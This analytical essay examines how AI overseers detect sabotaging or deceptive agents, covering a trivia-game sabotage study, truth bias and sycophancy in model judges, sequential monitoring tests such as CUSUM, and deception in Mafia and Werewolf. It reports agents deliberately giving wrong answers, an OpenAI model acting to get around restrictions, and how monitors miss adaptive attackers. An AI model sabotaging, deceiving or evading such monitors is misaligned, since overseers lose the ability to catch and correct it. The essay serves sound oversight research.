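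This is a useful kind of generality, but narrower than the one Musaffar and colleagues claim. *Learning to Lie* itself points out that real tasks, unlike a trivia game, often have delayed feedback and ambiguous outcomes. The paper presents this as a limit on its saboteur, which needs accurate information about who was right. For the same reason, it limits an overseer that counts errors. If nobody knows the right answer for months, such an overseer has nothing to count and would need some other evidence of correctness.

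Even within the game, the correct answer arrives after the players have committed their points. "Real-time" detection by an overseer that needs this answer can therefore warn the players about the next round but cannot prevent the loss in the current one. This may be acceptable in a game of 25 rounds, but it would not help if a single bad answer could do most of the damage.

### A test without the key

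The most informative experiment would repeat the 10-round test on the same 50 samples without the answer key. The earlier test removed the difficulty ratings and influence points but kept the key. Three of the four models improved in that test, perhaps because the correct answers made up a larger part of the remaining information.

A full version of the experiment would compare several forms of the record:

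- the complete record, as in the original test;
- the record without the correct option, and with a prompt that no longer mentions it;
- the same record with the chat removed as well, or edited to hide answers and comments on earlier results;
- only the assistant's choices and the correct options, with a plain error count as the benchmark.

If o3 still scored about 82% without the key, the claim that it can recognise sabotage from behaviour would be much stronger. If its accuracy then fell when the chat was also removed, it had probably been relying on the players' own suspicions or on leaked answers. A fall to around 50% without the key would mean that the model had relied on knowing who was right.

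Fifty samples are enough to detect a large effect, because o3 would judge each sample both with and without the key. If removing the key turned eight of o3's correct verdicts into wrong ones and corrected none of its wrong ones, its accuracy would fall from 82% to 66%. Chance alone would produce such a one-sided change less than 1% of the time. Detecting a smaller effect would require more teams.

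As another check, the experimenters could falsify the answer key for the honest samples so that the assistant appeared to be wrong in seven rounds out of ten, without changing anyone's behaviour. An overseer that judged the behaviour should still call most of these assistants honest, while one that counted errors would call them saboteurs. Neither test needs new players, and each run over the 10-round set takes only 50 prompts.

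## Why untrained overseers call almost every agent honest

In the single-round test, the untuned models had zero recall and a zero false positive rate, which means they never made an accusation. An overseer would produce this result if it could not tell an attack from an ordinary round, or if it could but needed more than one round of evidence before making an accusation.

### Sensitivity and criterion

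Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgement, measures these two things separately. It assumes that every case raises some amount of suspicion in the judge, who flags the case if the suspicion passes a threshold. Hostile cases raise more suspicion on average, but some honest cases look worse than some hostile ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion in hostile cases and in honest ones. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Both follow from recall (H) and the false positive rate (F):

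d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A judge with a d′ of 0 is guessing. A judge that is reluctant to flag has a positive c, and one that flags readily has a negative c. An overseer with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 0.4.

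If both rates are zero, both values of z are minus infinity and d′ is undefined. Researchers usually avoid this by adding half a case to each count. With 260 attacks and 365 other rounds, that gives a d′ of about 0.1, but any judge that never flags anything would get the same value, however well it can tell the cases apart. The single-round result therefore shows that the models' thresholds were very high, but doesn't measure their sensitivity.

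Yes-or-no verdicts can hide large differences between overseers that graded scores reveal. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot in which four commercial models judged whether students or AI systems had written short German chat messages. With any of five prompts, each model called at most 16% of the AI messages "AI". But the models also rated their confidence, which let Laubrock estimate how often a random AI message looked more suspicious than a random human one. Guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 69% and 90%, depending on the prompt, while GPT-5.4-mini scored between 20% and 34%, which means it usually rated the human message as more suspicious.

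Musaffar and colleagues let their overseers answer with only two labels, so they have no such scores. They could rerun the same prompts and ask for a probability of sabotage, but this doesn't always help, because some models are almost as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Google's gemma-3-27b was about 16 points less confident when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation than when it correctly accepted one, but Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b gave average confidence ratings of 94.4 out of 100 when it was wrong and 94.9 when it was right. An alternative is to use the probabilities that a model assigns to the two labels, if its developer makes them available.

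### Sycophancy towards other machines

Musaffar and colleagues attribute the benign bias to sycophancy and suggest that their overseers were as agreeable towards another machine as language models tend to be towards people. They find it notable that the bias persisted even though the prompt told the overseers to look for adversarial behaviour.

That detail does not fit well with the explanation that the overseer was eager to please. An overseer trying to please the person who wrote the prompt would have reported some saboteurs. It also can't have been agreeing with the assistant's claim to be honest, because the assistant never made one. And when players complained about the assistant in the chat, agreeing with them would have meant flagging it.

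The usual test for sycophancy is to add someone's opinion to a question and see whether the answer moves towards it. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models defer more on subjective questions than on objective ones, and more to an authority than to an ordinary user. The trivia study made no such comparison, but its prompt warned that people may distrust the AI even when it is helping, and a model could have taken this as its operator's opinion. Running the same rounds with the opposite warning, that people may trust the AI too much, would show whether the verdicts move towards the opinion implied by the prompt.

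Newer models are still prone to sycophancy. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* tested models on maths problems that contradicted themselves, and GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, behaved sycophantically on 36% of them. It also found that training on human feedback makes the problem worse. This test is closer to an overseer's situation, since the model has to reject the material it is given. But that material still comes from the user, whereas the trivia overseer was judging a third party.

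An experiment in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) might have separated sycophancy from a general readiness to believe. Six models judged 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, and then a simulated user contradicted every verdict. All six ended up calling more reviews genuine, even though the user argued for "fake" whenever a model had said "genuine". Agreeing with the user would not by itself explain this shift in a model that had initially called nearly everything genuine.

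However, the published figures contradict each other. GPT-4.1 supposedly changed 31 verdicts and ended with eight more "genuine" ones than before. That would require changing at least 19 verdicts from "fake" to "genuine", but it had only 15 "fake" verdicts to change. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effects of pressure.

### A sensible low prior

A cautious overseer might also stay silent because one round is not enough evidence. Suppose it can see that the assistant answered wrongly. This is about 2.8 times as likely with the hostile assistant as with the honest one (69% against 25%). Sabotage is then the more probable explanation only if

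prior odds × 2.8 > 1

which requires a prior probability above about 26%. An overseer that starts from 2% should raise its estimate to only about 5%. "Honest" is then the right verdict on every round with a wrong answer, unless the chat or the influence points add much stronger evidence.

In the test, 60% of the rounds came from the hostile phase, so a wrong answer was an attack about 80% of the time. But the printed prompt doesn't include the 60% figure or any other base rate, and it doesn't specify how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a saboteur were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the overseer should flag a wrong answer whenever the prior probability of a hostile round exceeds about 3%.

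The low-prior explanation fits the scores of o3 and GPT-4.1, which were right about 80% of the time once they saw five or ten rounds. It fits GPT-4.1-mini less well, because that model called every 5-round sample honest when it answered without written reasoning. If the hostile assistant's lies were independent, about one in six of its 5-round samples would contain five wrong answers. Five wrong answers are about 160 times as likely from the hostile assistant as from an honest one, so calling such a sample honest would be justified only if the prior probability of hostility were below 0.6%.

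The model may also have expected honest assistants to do worse than they did, because the prompt warned about hard questions. If it assumed that an honest assistant is right only half the time, five wrong answers would be about five times as likely from the hostile assistant as from an honest one, and any prior probability of hostility below about 16% would justify silence.

If a low prior kept the overseer from flagging attacks in the trivia study, telling it that 40% of rounds are attacks should make it start flagging them. Models do respond to such statements, though not always by the right amount. Laubrock told several open-weight models that either 20% or 80% of a set of texts came from an AI. An ideal judge's odds that a given text came from an AI would be 16 times higher with the 80% prompt than with the 20% prompt. Models with only their initial training shifted their odds by less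 than that, and most versions with further training as assistants shifted them by more.

### Truth bias in people and models

People also tend to believe what others tell them. Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, holds that people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from third parties among the triggers for suspicion. A 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people told lies from truths with 54% accuracy on average, where guessing would give 50%. Professional experience, such as police work, did not significantly improve accuracy.

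Language models can be more trusting than people. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024), people and models made nearly 1,000 judgements of honesty. People called 59% to 64% of messages truthful, depending on the prompt, and models called 67% to 99% truthful. GPT-4 did not suspect deception unless someone asked it about honesty. The trivia overseers were asked about honesty, so explaining why they did not flag deception requires a bias that persists despite an explicit warning.

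Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, tested for one. They gave eight models 200 hotel reviews from an existing collection, half by real guests and half by people paid to invent a stay. One of their three prompts said that the text "might be deceptive or truthful". Under that prompt, their published accuracies and shares of "truthful" verdicts imply these results for the six main models:

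| Model | Fakes caught | Genuine reviews flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75% | 26% | 74.5% | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 2% | 55.0% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 20% | 61.0% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 80% | about 61% | 59.5% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43% | 26% | 58.5% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47% | 46% | 50.5% | 0.0 | 0.1 |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 both have poor accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 has almost no bias towards either answer, but it cannot tell fake reviews from genuine ones. GPT-4.1 seems to have some ability to tell them apart, but it calls 93% of reviews truthful. Its estimated sensitivity is rough because it rests on only two false alarms. Jittham's baseline test gave similar figures for both models.

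When another prompt told the models that exactly half the reviews were deceptive, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine reviews. Its criterion fell to about 1.3. It should be 0 for a judge who knows that half the cases are fake and weighs both kinds of error equally, so a low prior explains only part of GPT-4.1's reluctance to call reviews fake. Barkett and colleagues call this reluctance sycophantic, but none of their prompts contained an opinion for the model to agree with.

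Averaged over the three prompts, the three reasoning models (o3, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) called 59% of reviews truthful, compared with 71% for the others. But results for reasoning models varied widely. R1 called 92.5% of reviews truthful under a neutral prompt, and o4-mini, another reasoning model, caught only 7% of the fakes.

Lower bias does not guarantee good detection either. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies with Google's gemini-1.5-flash that varied the share of lies, the kind of communication and the persona the model adopted. The model's best accuracy was 57.7%. Michigan State University (2025) concludes in its account of the work that AI is not yet reliable for detecting deception.

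In the trivia study, o3 is the most informative case. It had almost no truth bias on hotel reviews, but it presumably flagged no agents when judging single rounds, since Musaffar and colleagues report the same result for all untuned models. A low prior on adversarial intent can explain this more easily than a general tendency to believe. For GPT-4.1, both may have contributed.

The comparison with reviews has limits, because a reviewer's own words are the evidence. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), models often treated specific detail as a sign of truth, and vagueness and hesitation as signs of lying. The trivia assistant wrote nothing, so it gave no such signs. An overseer with the answer key also did not have to believe a false statement to call the assistant honest, because it could see that the answer was wrong and still assume an honest mistake.

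### What 50 training examples can change

After fine-tuning on 50 single rounds, GPT-4.1-mini caught every attack. The fine-tuning could have changed its criterion, its sensitivity or the features it uses.

A change in threshold may be enough to explain the difference between the untuned and fine-tuned models. If the only useful evidence in a round is whether the assistant was wrong, a consistent overseer can flag nothing, flag every wrong answer or flag everything. The untuned model did the first, and the fine-tuned model's results closely match the second. The untuned model may already have found wrong answers more suspicious but had too high a threshold to flag them. Training on a set in which half the assistants were hostile would have taught it that attacks are common. If this explanation is right, stating the base rate in the prompt might have worked as well as fine-tuning.

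Examples can also improve sensitivity by showing a model which features go with which label. When Laubrock put 16 labelled texts before each chat message, sensitivity rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests, but two labelled texts hardly helped. Researchers could check whether fine-tuning improved sensitivity in the trivia study by comparing the untuned model's probabilities for attack rounds and ordinary ones. If those probabilities were already well separated, fine-tuning mainly moved the threshold.

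What a model learns in one setting may not hold in another. Laubrock also fine-tuned a small open model, OLMo 2 7B, on about 2,000 news articles with correct "human" or "AI" labels, mixed into 20,000 ordinary conversations. It became better at recognising AI text in other newspaper articles and in textbook summaries. But on the chat messages, it tended to mistake AI text for human text and vice versa, because some features that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats. Similarly, a trivia overseer that has learned to treat wrong answers as sabotage would raise a false alarm in about half of all rounds if paired with an honest assistant that is right half the time.

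### Overseers that flag too much

Other prompts and tasks make models more likely to answer "deceptive". Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 66.5% of the hotel reviews truthful when Barkett and colleagues asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, but only 29% when the prompt said that the text might be deceptive. Velutharambath and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step replaced a bias towards "truthful" with one towards "deceptive". Models also flag deception too often in the negotiation game Diplomacy.

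Chen and colleagues found the most extreme case in their restaurant task. Each recommendation either met all of the user's requirements or broke exactly one, and a visible customer review always exposed the problem. The prompt warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong. On average, the five models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations, but they also rejected 39% of the good ones. When the assistant added a detailed account of how it had checked its work, they rejected 60% of the good ones. Sensitivity hardly changed, while the criterion moved from about −0.9 to −1.6.

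The effect was strongest in qwen3-next-80b, which rejected 58% of good recommendations without an account and 96% with the most elaborate one. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed little. About 60% of the false alarms included the objection that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews removed that objection and many of the false alarms. But three of the five models still became more suspicious as the accounts grew more detailed, sometimes because they treated a requirement as unmet when no review confirmed it.

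These models were checking for errors rather than malice, so their bias may not carry over to judgements of intent. But it shows that a model can be good at finding problems and still have a badly placed threshold for flagging them. With equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, the extra suspicion that detailed accounts caused would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

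## How evidence adds up over rounds

An overseer that reads one round at a time will misjudge some rounds, so its designer has to decide how many suspicious rounds are enough to classify the agent as malicious. Musaffar and colleagues counted the rounds that the fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini flagged, and classified the assistant as malicious once the count exceeded a threshold n. They varied n from 1 to 15 and report that accuracy peaked at about 78% at n = 3, when four flags were needed.

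### What the 78% measures

Musaffar and colleagues do not define this accuracy, but their per-round results allow a rough check of two possible definitions. If accuracy is based on one verdict per game, the lowest thresholds would score best, because every game contains a saboteur. If it is based on separate verdicts for the honest and hostile phases, n = 3 should score between 89% and 96%, and a higher threshold should do better still. Neither definition fits a peak of 78% at n = 3.

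Another reading that fits well is that the verdict was updated after every round and counted as correct if it matched that round ("malicious" for an attack, "normal" for anything else). The published rates would then imply about 79% accuracy at n = 3 and about 78% at n = 2 and n = 4. Even a perfect alarm that went off in round 11 of every game would score only 82%, because it would keep calling the assistant malicious in rounds when the assistant told the truth. The rule's 78% would be close to that maximum, but it would be a poor measure of how often the rule misjudges an agent.

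Musaffar and colleagues call the result comparable to their best scores for 5 and 10 rounds, but they may be comparing different quantities, because those scores are the share of windows labelled correctly.

### Why a fixed count fails over time

Honest agents collect flags too. If the overseer flags an honest agent in a share f of rounds, and the rounds are independent, the chance of more than three flags in ten rounds is

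P(more than 3 flags) = 1 − Σₖ C(10, k) × fᵏ × (1 − f)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

with k running from 0 to 3, and C(10, k) the number of ways to choose k rounds out of ten. At the published false positive rate of 17.8%, this is about 9%. That rate covers all rounds without an attack, including those in the hostile phase. If the false alarms all fell in the honest phase, which they would if the overseer was flagging wrong answers, the honest assistant's rate would be about 25% and its chance of condemnation about 22%.

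The count never goes down, so the risk grows with every round:

| Rounds played by an honest agent | Chance of more than 3 flags, at 17.8% per round | At 25% per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 22% |
| 25 | 67% | 90% |
| 50 | 98.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A better overseer only delays the problem. With a false positive rate of 1% per round, an honest agent would still have a 99% chance of collecting more than three flags in 1,000 rounds. Raising n also delays it, but gives a real saboteur more time. The rule fails mainly because it ignores the rounds in which the overseer saw nothing wrong, although those rounds are evidence of honesty.

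### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that counts both kinds of evidence. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a running total after each observation and stops as soon as the total is high or low enough. The total is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for everything seen so far. For an overseer that either flags a round or clears it, the total after n rounds is

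Λₙ = Σᵢ ln [ P(verdict i | hostile) / P(verdict i | honest) ]

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the rounds' likelihood ratios. The designer chooses two acceptable error rates, α for false alarms and β for missed saboteurs. *Differentially Private Algorithms for Statistical Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives the usual limits:

- upper limit = ln[(1 − β) / α]; at or above it, call the agent hostile
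- lower limit = ln[β / (1 − α)]; at or below it, call the agent honest

Between the limits, the overseer keeps watching.

In the trivia game, the fine-tuned model flagged every attack, and attacks made up 69% of hostile rounds. If it also flagged 17.8% of the remaining hostile rounds, it flagged the hostile assistant in about 75% of rounds overall. With rates of 0.75 for a hostile agent and 0.178 for an honest one, each verdict changes the total by:

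- flag: ln(0.75 / 0.178) ≈ +1.44
- clear round: ln(0.25 / 0.822) ≈ −1.19

For a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, the limits on the total are about 4.55 and −2.99. Four flags in a row bring the total to 5.75 and raise the alarm, while three rounds in a row without a flag bring it to −3.57 and clear the agent. A mixed record takes longer to reach either limit because a round without a flag cancels most of the effect of a flag.

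On average, the test would need about six rounds to flag a hostile agent and five to clear an honest one. A test with a fixed number of rounds would need 11 for the same error rates. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a survey of the field, calls this efficiency an "extraordinary optimality property". Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and all follow the same distribution.

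The test is also reliable only if the designer assumed the right flag rates. An honest agent that makes more mistakes than expected will be flagged more often. At a flag rate of 25% per round, its chance of a false alarm rises to nearly 3%. Above about 45%, the total tends to rise rather than fall, and the test will often classify an agent as adversarial when it is merely bad at the task.

### An agent that turns hostile midway

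Wald's test assumes that an agent is either hostile from the start or never hostile, but the trivia assistant was honest for ten rounds, by which time the test would usually have cleared it. Without a lower limit, the overseer would keep watching, but the total would have fallen to about −7 by the end of round 10. At an average gain of 0.78 per hostile round, the total would take about 15 more rounds to reach 4.55, and the hostile phase lasts only that long. An agent's early good behaviour therefore offsets the evidence of its later sabotage.

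CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, solves this problem by not letting the total fall below zero. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for quality control in factories. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give the rule as

Wₙ₊₁ = max(0, Wₙ + ln[ P(verdict n+1 | hostile) / P(verdict n+1 | honest) ])

with W₀ = 0 and an alarm when W reaches a chosen limit. While the agent is honest, the total tends downwards and keeps returning to zero. After the agent turns, the total tends upwards from wherever it happens to be.

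Suppose the overseer has flagged two of the ten honest rounds, the third and the seventh, before the assistant turns hostile in round 11:

| Round | Overseer's verdict | Plain total | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | clear | −6.65 | 0 |
| 11 | flag | −5.21 | 1.44 |
| 12 | flag | −3.77 | 2.88 |
| 13 | clear | −4.96 | 1.69 |
| 14 | flag | −3.52 | 3.12 |
| 15 | flag | −2.08 | 4.56 |

With a limit of 4.55, CUSUM raises the alarm in round 15, when the plain total is still well below zero.

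CUSUM will also eventually raise a false alarm on every honest agent, but its designer can control how long that takes on average. With this limit and a false positive rate of 17.8%, an honest agent goes about 350 rounds before a false alarm, compared with 22 under the rule of more than three flags. With a false positive rate of 25%, CUSUM's average falls to about 110 rounds. After an agent turns hostile, CUSUM takes about six rounds to detect the change. The flag count would take only about three in this game, partly because false flags from the honest phase still count toward its total.

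Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the detection delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so making false alarms ten times rarer would add only about three rounds here. They also report that no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay, as long as the rounds are independent and the designer knows how often the overseer flags each kind of agent.

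The trivia assistant would have been harder to catch than these averages suggest, because it lied less at first. If the overseer flagged only half of its early hostile rounds, CUSUM would take about 14 rounds to raise the alarm.

### Dependence between rounds

Successive rounds of a team's game are unlikely to be independent, because the same three people write the chat throughout. One player who dislikes the assistant could prompt a flag in round after round. An overseer that treats each complaint as independent evidence will become overconfident.

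Ville's inequality (1939) limits false alarms even when rounds are not independent. The chance that an honest agent's likelihood ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the overseer watches. To keep the risk of a false alarm over the agent's whole career to at most 1%, the overseer can set the alarm threshold for the summed log-likelihood ratio at ln(100), or about 4.61. CUSUM loses this guarantee because it keeps resetting its total to zero.

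*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) applies the same inequality to deployed agents. Its guarantee against false alarms requires only that an honest agent's chance of a bad outcome, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds an agreed rate. In the trivia game, a hostile player or a run of hard questions could push the overseer's flag rate above 17.8% and break that condition. An attacker that adapts to the monitor can cause some extra harm without triggering an alarm, and the proven limit on that harm grows roughly with the square root of the deployment's length.

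Sequential tests already work with language models as judges, though for detecting failure rather than malice. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) starts from the scores that a judge gives an agent after each step of a task. It trains a simple statistical model on past runs with known outcomes to estimate how much more likely each sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one. It then sets the alarm limit from the highest values that successful runs reached. The method doesn't assume that steps are independent, because the limit comes from complete runs.

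On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the target was to stop at most 40% of the runs that would have succeeded. Applying that target directly to the judge's raw scores stopped 60% of those runs, while *E-valuator* stopped 31%. *E-valuator* also stopped 78% of the failing runs, compared with 84% for the raw scores. A judge's score of 0.4 therefore does not mean a 40% false-alarm rate, especially when the overseer checks the score after every step and has many chances to be wrong.

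The method needs enough honest runs. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ, the number of successful runs used to set the limit must be at least

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Guaranteeing a 1% rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 runs. The trivia study has only 25 honest phases, enough to guarantee a rate of about 11% over ten rounds. The method also needs examples of the runs it is meant to catch. Failed runs are plentiful, but few organisations have a collection of runs by known saboteurs.

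### Few flags are right when saboteurs are rare

Even with a reliable limit on false alarms, most flags can be wrong if the base rate is low. Suppose an overseer has 82% recall and 82% specificity (the share of honest agents that it clears), in line with the best untuned accuracy in the trivia study. If one agent in 1,000 is hostile, then among 1,000 agents the expected numbers are:

- hostile agents flagged: 0.82 × 1 = 0.82
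- honest agents flagged: 0.18 × 999 ≈ 179.8

Precision = 0.82 / (0.82 + 179.8) ≈ 0.45%

About one flag in 220 is correct. A flag raises the probability that an agent is hostile from 0.1% to 0.45%, so a flagged agent is still almost certainly honest.

The sequential test does better but does not remove the problem. At its chosen error rates of 1% and 5%, about one in 12 flagged agents would be hostile, because Wald's limits do not take the base rate into account. A flagged agent is more likely to be hostile than honest only if its total exceeds ln(999), or about 6.9. Five flags in a row would be enough if the rounds were independent.

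Repeating the 82% test on new stretches of the same agent's work would also help if its errors were independent. Five flags in a row would then raise the probability of hostility to about 66%. But an honest agent with an unusual style may look suspicious every time, in which case the fifth flag adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

### Checks instead of verdicts

In this example, an organisation that shut down every flagged agent would lose about 219 honest agents for each saboteur it removed. It makes more sense to check the flagged agents, which would take about 220 checks per saboteur found, compared with 1,000 if agents were picked at random. The checks are worthwhile if stopping one saboteur is worth more than 220 checks. Checking only flagged agents would miss the 18% of saboteurs that the overseer clears, so some random checks would still be useful.

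A check has to be very accurate to justify a verdict. Suppose a person compares a flagged agent's work with the right answers, catches 95% of saboteurs and wrongly condemns 1% of honest agents. A positive result multiplies the odds of hostility by 95, from 1:219 to 95:219, or a probability of about 30%. A second check of the same quality would raise that probability to nearly 98%, but only if it relied on different evidence. If the same model reread the same record, it would probably repeat its first mistake.

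An overseer can scale its response to the running total. A moderate total might justify keeping fuller logs or testing the agent on questions with known answers, and a high one might justify pausing the agent while someone investigates. An extra test question does little harm to an honest agent, so the threshold for asking one can be low.

### Monitoring whole sequences in deployment

Adding up single-round verdicts loses any evidence in the order of events. A wrong answer that looks innocent by itself may look suspicious after several rounds in which the assistant won the team's trust. An overseer that reads the whole record can consider that pattern, which is a reason to use longer windows even when single-round verdicts are available.

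OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews a model's entire sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods, then paused that access after the model took unwanted actions to get around restrictions. It added the monitor before restoring limited access. Some of the model's steps had looked acceptable individually but led to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

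OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that the actions they missed were of low severity. It does not publish recall or a false positive rate, and replaying known failures could not have measured false alarms on ordinary work. OpenAI calls its first version deliberately conservative and says it is still reducing unnecessary interruptions, so there were evidently some false alarms. Outsiders cannot calculate what share of the pauses were justified.

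## Picking out deceivers in hidden-role games

Musaffar and colleagues suggested social deduction games as the next test for their overseers. Other researchers already use two such games, Mafia and Werewolf, to study deception by language models. The games suit this research because the rules determine which players are hostile, and the record is almost entirely what players say and how they vote.

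In a typical game of Mafia, two of the ten players are mafia and know each other's roles. The other eight are bystanders, who know only their own role. Everyone talks during the day and then votes one player out, and the mafia choose a bystander to kill each night. The bystanders win if they vote out both mafia, and the mafia win once they make up half of the remaining players. Werewolf works the same way, with werewolves and villagers, but usually adds special roles on the honest side. The Seer learns one player's role each night, and the Doctor protects one player from the werewolves.

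A language model that reads a transcript of such a game has a good deal of task knowledge. It knows the rules and which roles exist, and it probably also knows how players in the mafia role tend to behave, because the internet has plenty of advice on playing the game. Players try to find the deceivers by talking, so the content is the conversation itself. The overseer does not see who holds which role, which is the equivalent of the answer key.

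The model often knows the number of deceivers too. The base rate of deceivers is high, at two in ten players, and a model that has to name two mafia cannot call everyone honest, so a bias towards judging behaviour as benign has much less effect here.

### Naming the mafia from a transcript

In 2024 Byunghwa Yoo and Kyung-Joong Kim had language models read transcripts of human Mafia games and name the mafia. The models did significantly better than chance and improved as they read more of the game. Kao, Vats and Davis used the same method in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) to compare human deceivers with artificial ones. They ran 35 ten-player games in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played every role, and took 28 human games from an existing collection. GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then read the daytime part of each game and named two suspects. Kao and colleagues removed announcements of eliminated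 players' roles, which would have given the answer away.

GPT-4-Turbo read each game several times, first up to the end of day 1, then up to the end of day 2, and so on. Across these transcripts, it named at least one of the two mafia in 52.3% of cases for games played by GPT-4o and 58.6% for games played by humans, compared with 37.8% and 40.3% for guessing. It named both mafia in 8.1% and 12.6% of cases, compared with between 2% and 3% for guessing.

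The guessing figures are somewhat too low, because they allow guesses at players whom the mafia killed at night. Anyone who knows the rules can rule those victims out. In a ten-player game, the transcript up to day 3 contains two night victims, which leaves eight candidates. The chance that two random guesses include at least one of the mafia is then

1 − C(6, 2) / C(8, 2) = 1 − 15/28 ≈ 46%

| Transcript up to | At least one mafia named, GPT-4o games | Chance in ten-player games, without night victims | At least one mafia named, human games |
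|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% (11 of 35) | 38% | 46% (13 of 28) |
| Day 2 | 51% (18 of 35) | 42% | 57% (16 of 28) |
| Day 3 | 69% (22 of 32) | 46% | 74% (17 of 23) |
| Day 4 | 78% (7 of 9) | 52% | 63% (5 of 8) |

After one day of GPT-4o's games, the overseer did no better than guessing. By day 3 it was clearly better, succeeding 22 times out of 32, which guessing would match or beat only about 1% of the time. The day 4 result is less impressive than it looks, because a ten-player game gets that far only if exactly one of the three players voted out so far was mafia. An overseer could therefore succeed two times in three by naming any two of those three players, without reading the conversation.

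Even the day 3 result does not show how much GPT-4-Turbo inferred independently of the players. They had been voting on the same question for three days, and Kao and colleagues do not compare the overseer with a rule that names whoever received the most votes. Players also learn the role of everyone they vote out and might mention it the next day. The researchers describe removing the official announcements of these roles, but not players' remarks about them.

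### Whether models hide better than people

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people, because GPT-4-Turbo found the mafia less often in GPT-4o's games than in human games. They say this holds whatever the day of the game, but on day 4 GPT-4-Turbo did better on GPT-4o's games. It named at least one mafia member in seven of nine GPT-4o games and five of eight human games, and both members in two of nine and one of eight.

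The overall gap is also too small to support the conclusion. The averages cover 111 transcripts of GPT-4o's games and 87 of human ones, but these are overlapping records of only 35 and 28 games. Even if every transcript is treated as independent, which overstates the evidence, a gap of 6.4 points or more would arise by chance over a third of the time. Part of the gap comes from the human games having 9.5 players on average, which makes guessing slightly easier. The overseer beat Kao and colleagues' own figures for guessing by 14.5 points on GPT-4o's games and 18.3 on the human ones.

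The two sets of transcripts also differ greatly in length. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and its games about 29,500, while the human players' messages averaged six words and their games 430. Kao and colleagues rejected the idea that the long transcripts had overwhelmed GPT-4-Turbo, because its accuracy rose as the games went on. But its accuracy could rise with each extra day of play even if it missed details in a very long transcript. The human players were crowd workers recruited online, and Kao and colleagues discarded 16 of the 44 original games because people had not voted or had technical problems. Skilled human liars might have been much harder to detect.

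### Players who judge each other

An overseer can also be one of the players. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models, which they do not name, play eight-player Werewolf with four villagers, two werewolves, a Seer and a Doctor. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players recorded whether they thought it was. They report that the players' accusations of deception had a precision of 71% to 73%, and that 52% of all the players' judgements were correct.

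How good that precision is depends on the share of statements that were deceptive, which the paper reports inconsistently. Its abstract describes 7,320 statements from 100 games, with werewolves deceiving in 31% of turns. The results section describes 324 statements, 69.4% of which were labelled deceptive by their speakers, and an average of 32.4 statements per game, which suggests ten games rather than 100. In its breakdown by role, werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements (76%) deceptive. Another table, which sorts statements by type of deception, implies a rate of 40%.

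The counts behind the accuracy figures allow a direct check. Players correctly flagged 702 deceptive statements and missed 526, while they wrongly flagged 213 truthful ones and cleared 270. This gives:

Share deceptive = (702 + 526) / 1,711 ≈ 72%

Precision = 702 / (702 + 213) ≈ 77%

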